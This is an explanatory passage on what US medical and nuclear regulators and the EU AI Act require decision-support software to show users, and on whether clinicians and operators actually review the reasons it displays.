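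The prize would have had to be about 156 points, three times its actual size, for the chatbot to be worth using. This fits the limits Miller set for his proposal. A specialist with a few days to decide on one puzzling lesion can weigh the evidence for each diagnosis, but a doctor who has to screen 200 images before the end of a shift can't do that for every image.

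## What do regulators require an aid to show?

A regulator may have to approve a hospital's software or a plant's control room, so the designers don't decide alone what it shows. US medical and nuclear regulators and the European Union have all set out what an aid should show, but some of it isn't binding.

| | Binding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| US medicine | Four criteria in a 2016 statute | The regulator's guidance on what the criteria mean |
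| US nuclear power | Regulations and each plant's licence | NUREG-0700, the guidelines that staff use to review designs |
| European Union | The AI Act, from the dates on which each part applies | The European Commission's guidelines on the Act |

### Which medical software is exempt

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore oversees it, and may have to clear or approve it before anyone can sell it. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Exempt software has to meet all four of these criteria:

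1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations.

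Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA regulates it. The exemption in effect replaces a regulator's check with a clinician's.

Whether software meets the first criterion depends on how raw its input is. A program that works from a radiologist's written report can be exempt, but one that reads the scan can't be exempt, however well it explains its conclusion. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while repeated readings from a continuous monitor count as a pattern. Exempt software therefore mostly adds interpretation to data that a person or a regulated device has already interpreted.

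Under the FDA's reading, software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, but passes if it lists possible diagnoses or treatments, even in ranked order. The criterion therefore does not follow the distinction between status and command displays. In the battlefield experiment described earlier, though, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy even when it came as a ranked list of every option.

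### What the clinician must be able to review

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. It isn't binding, and a developer can take another approach that satisfies the statute. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving the clinician four kinds of information:

- **Purpose:** what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients.
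- **Inputs:** what medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- **Method and validation:** a plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable.
- **The patient:** the relevant facts about this patient and what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

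A doctor who knew the laboratory had mixed up the morning's blood samples could use the list of inputs to see whether the mix-up mattered. But only the last kind of information has to be in the software's output. The developer can put the other three in the labelling, which a doctor may have read months ago or never read.

The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline. It makes no exception for complex or proprietary software. However, it sets no test of whether the displayed rationale reflects how the software reached its advice, so a clinician could carefully review reasons that had little to do with the advice.

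### Two lists of treatments

The FDA illustrates the fourth criterion with two nearly identical programs, one for cancer and one for depression. Each searches a database of clinical studies and gives the doctor a ranked list of authorised treatments. In both cases the inputs are clear, and the doctor should have enough time and training to assess the studies.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
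|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Provided | Not provided |
| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings and contraindications | Shown | Not shown |
| Result | Exempt | Regulated as a device |

Suppose the treatment at the top of the depression list did well in studies of people under 65, and the patient is 78. If the doctor could see which studies most closely matched the patient, they would notice that none matched well. The list alone would give them no reason to suspect this.

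The two programs might be equally accurate, since the FDA sets no minimum accuracy for the exemption. Training on a large amount of data isn't enough to qualify either. In another of the FDA's examples, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest what to do after a mammogram. The software isn't exempt because the doctor can't find out which information it took from the patient's record, which variables mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on cases that weren't used to build it.

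### Why urgent software fails

The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, citing Cummings's 2004 paper on time-critical decisions.

For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program as a device if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, as it does an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The 24-hour version could display the same reasons, but the FDA assumes that nobody would have time to use them.

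This fits the earlier finding that operators with only seconds to act gain little from anything beyond an instruction. Software for urgent decisions may still be a good idea, but if the clinician can't check the advice at the time, someone else has to check the software beforehand, as aviation authorities do with collision warnings.

The rule's weakness is that it treats time as a property of the task. Choosing a cancer drug is not an emergency, but reading five study reports at 20 minutes each would take a doctor an hour and 40 minutes, which few doctors have for one patient.

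### One recommendation or several

The FDA's previous guidance dated from 28 September 2022, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. Under it, software that gave one specific recommendation generally failed the third criterion. This gave developers a reason to add inferior options to a list even when only one treatment made sense.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists a more relaxed approach to single recommendations as one of the main changes in 2026. The FDA still considers that a specific output fails the criterion, but it does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

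This protects developers less than the exemption does, because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without a new law. The policy also relies on the developer to judge when only one option is appropriate. A program may present a single answer because it has overlooked the right diagnosis.

### Control rooms

NRC staff use NUREG-0700 to assess whether a plant's displays and controls suit the people who operate them. The details below come from the third revision, O'Hara and Fleger's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020). The fourth revision, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (January 2026), makes minor updates to five sections and adds a new one, but does not list the automation section as changed.

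For automation in general, the NRC wants the display to show the system's current goal, its progress, the process and reasoning it is using, and its inputs and their quality. The display should also show the equipment the system controls. For example, if a tank starts to leak, an automatic system that controls its water level can keep the level normal as long as it pumps water in fast enough. An operator who sees only the level may not know that anything is wrong.

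If the automation is more reliable in some situations than others, the display should show how reliable it is in the current one. The NRC suggests green for conditions that the designers planned for, yellow when conditions start to differ from these, and red when operators can no longer rely on the system. The colours could help if they distinguish situations in which the operator should trust different sources, although confidence labels brought no overall gain in the experiment with unmanned vehicles.

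A further set of guidelines covers what the NRC calls computerized operator support systems, which do things like diagnosing faults and recommending responses. Unlike the safety parameter display, these aids are optional. If a plant installs one, operators should be able to:

- understand the logic of the analysis
- ask for the rules, knowledge and solutions behind it, in as much detail as they want
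- see how certain the system is and why
- get an alert when a problem is beyond the system's capabilities
- see which rules it used for each question or conclusion.

These guidelines come close to describing MYCIN. The NRC even gives the example of certainty factors from −1 to +1. Most of the guidelines come from a 1994 report, when expert systems were the obvious choice for such aids. The designer of a neural network could satisfy the guideline about certainty, but would have to find a substitute for the rules, and that substitute might not accurately reflect how the network reached its conclusion.

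The NRC and the FDA also differ in that the FDA worries about clinicians relying too much on software, while the NRC warns that operators who can't understand the basis for a recommendation "will not use it". The NRC does address overreliance elsewhere. For example, it says that operators should be able to verify and override a computer-based procedure, and that their training should ensure they aren't reluctant to go against it.

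Some urgent actions, such as shutting down the reactor and starting emergency cooling, must happen faster than operators can reliably perform them, so designers automate them and the operator acts as a backup. The NRC doesn't expect anyone to review the reasons before the machine acts.

### The operator and the person affected

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The "provider" develops the system, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or bank.

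Three articles, as adopted in 2024, deal with understanding the system's output:

| Article | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14 | The person overseeing the system | The means to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
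| 86 | The person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

A person can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it, as when a doctor understands what "60% risk of pneumonia" means but not why this patient got that score. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't clearly entitle an operator to reasons for each recommendation. It does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses part of Woods's complaint about responsibility without authority.

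Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. If a bank refuses a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's score, the applicant can ask the bank to explain, but the article gives no such right to the loan officer who relied on the score. The explanation also comes after the decision, too late to help the officer catch an error. The article may still help the officer indirectly, because a bank that has to explain its refusals has an incentive to buy a system that gives reasons for its scores.

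The Article 86 right to an explanation has large gaps for the kinds of operator considered here. It covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient can't use it to demand an explanation if their doctor used a diagnostic program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

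The amendment neither changed nor postponed Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether AI in a power station or a product can be high-risk. According to the European Union, a system qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it only assists users or improves performance. A program that diagnoses leaks to prevent accidents should count, while one that helps operators save fuel should not. Many aids serve both purposes, and the provider decides how to describe them.

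### Will anyone review the reasons?

These rules assume that enough people will review an aid's reasons if they can. The FDA's fourth criterion concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, not what they actually do. The NRC suggests that operators acknowledge each step of a computer-based procedure, perhaps by pressing the Return key, to stay aware of the procedure's status, but they can press a key without reading anything. Article 14 is meant to keep people aware of automation bias, but many students in the space-capsule experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check the aid.

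Experiments on explanations give little reason for confidence that people will catch errors by reading a program's reasons. Suppose 300 of a program's 10,000 recommendations a year are wrong, and clinicians notice half of the errors when they read the reasons. The FDA would treat the software the same way whether clinicians always read the reasons, letting 150 wrong recommendations through, or read them one time in ten, letting 285 through.

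Other critics think the FDA is too strict. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints, including one from the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, that the 2022 version added conditions that were arguably not in the statute and held back innovation. The statute doesn't mention urgent decisions or full study reports. The rule on urgency still follows fairly directly from the statute's wording, since nobody can review reasons without time to read them. The case for requiring full reports is weaker, because doctors may be more likely to read a good summary. The FDA partly accepts this, and advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading clinicians.

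The best defence of the rules is that reasons can be useful even if most clinicians ignore them. A hospital committee can spend days studying the validation results before it buys the software, and Article 13 requires information for deployers partly for this purpose. Occasional review can also expose a repeated fault. Suppose all 300 errors come from the same cause, such as a blood test recorded in the wrong units. Clinicians who notice only one error in 20 have about a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the first 60. If they report it, the developer can prevent the other 240. This doesn't help with errors that happen only once, and it works only if someone reports the problem and someone acts on the report.

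The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. This is the closest it comes to testing the assumption, but it does not specify what clinicians would have to do in such a test. Showing that clinicians can find the study reports would be much easier than showing that they reject a wrong recommendation.
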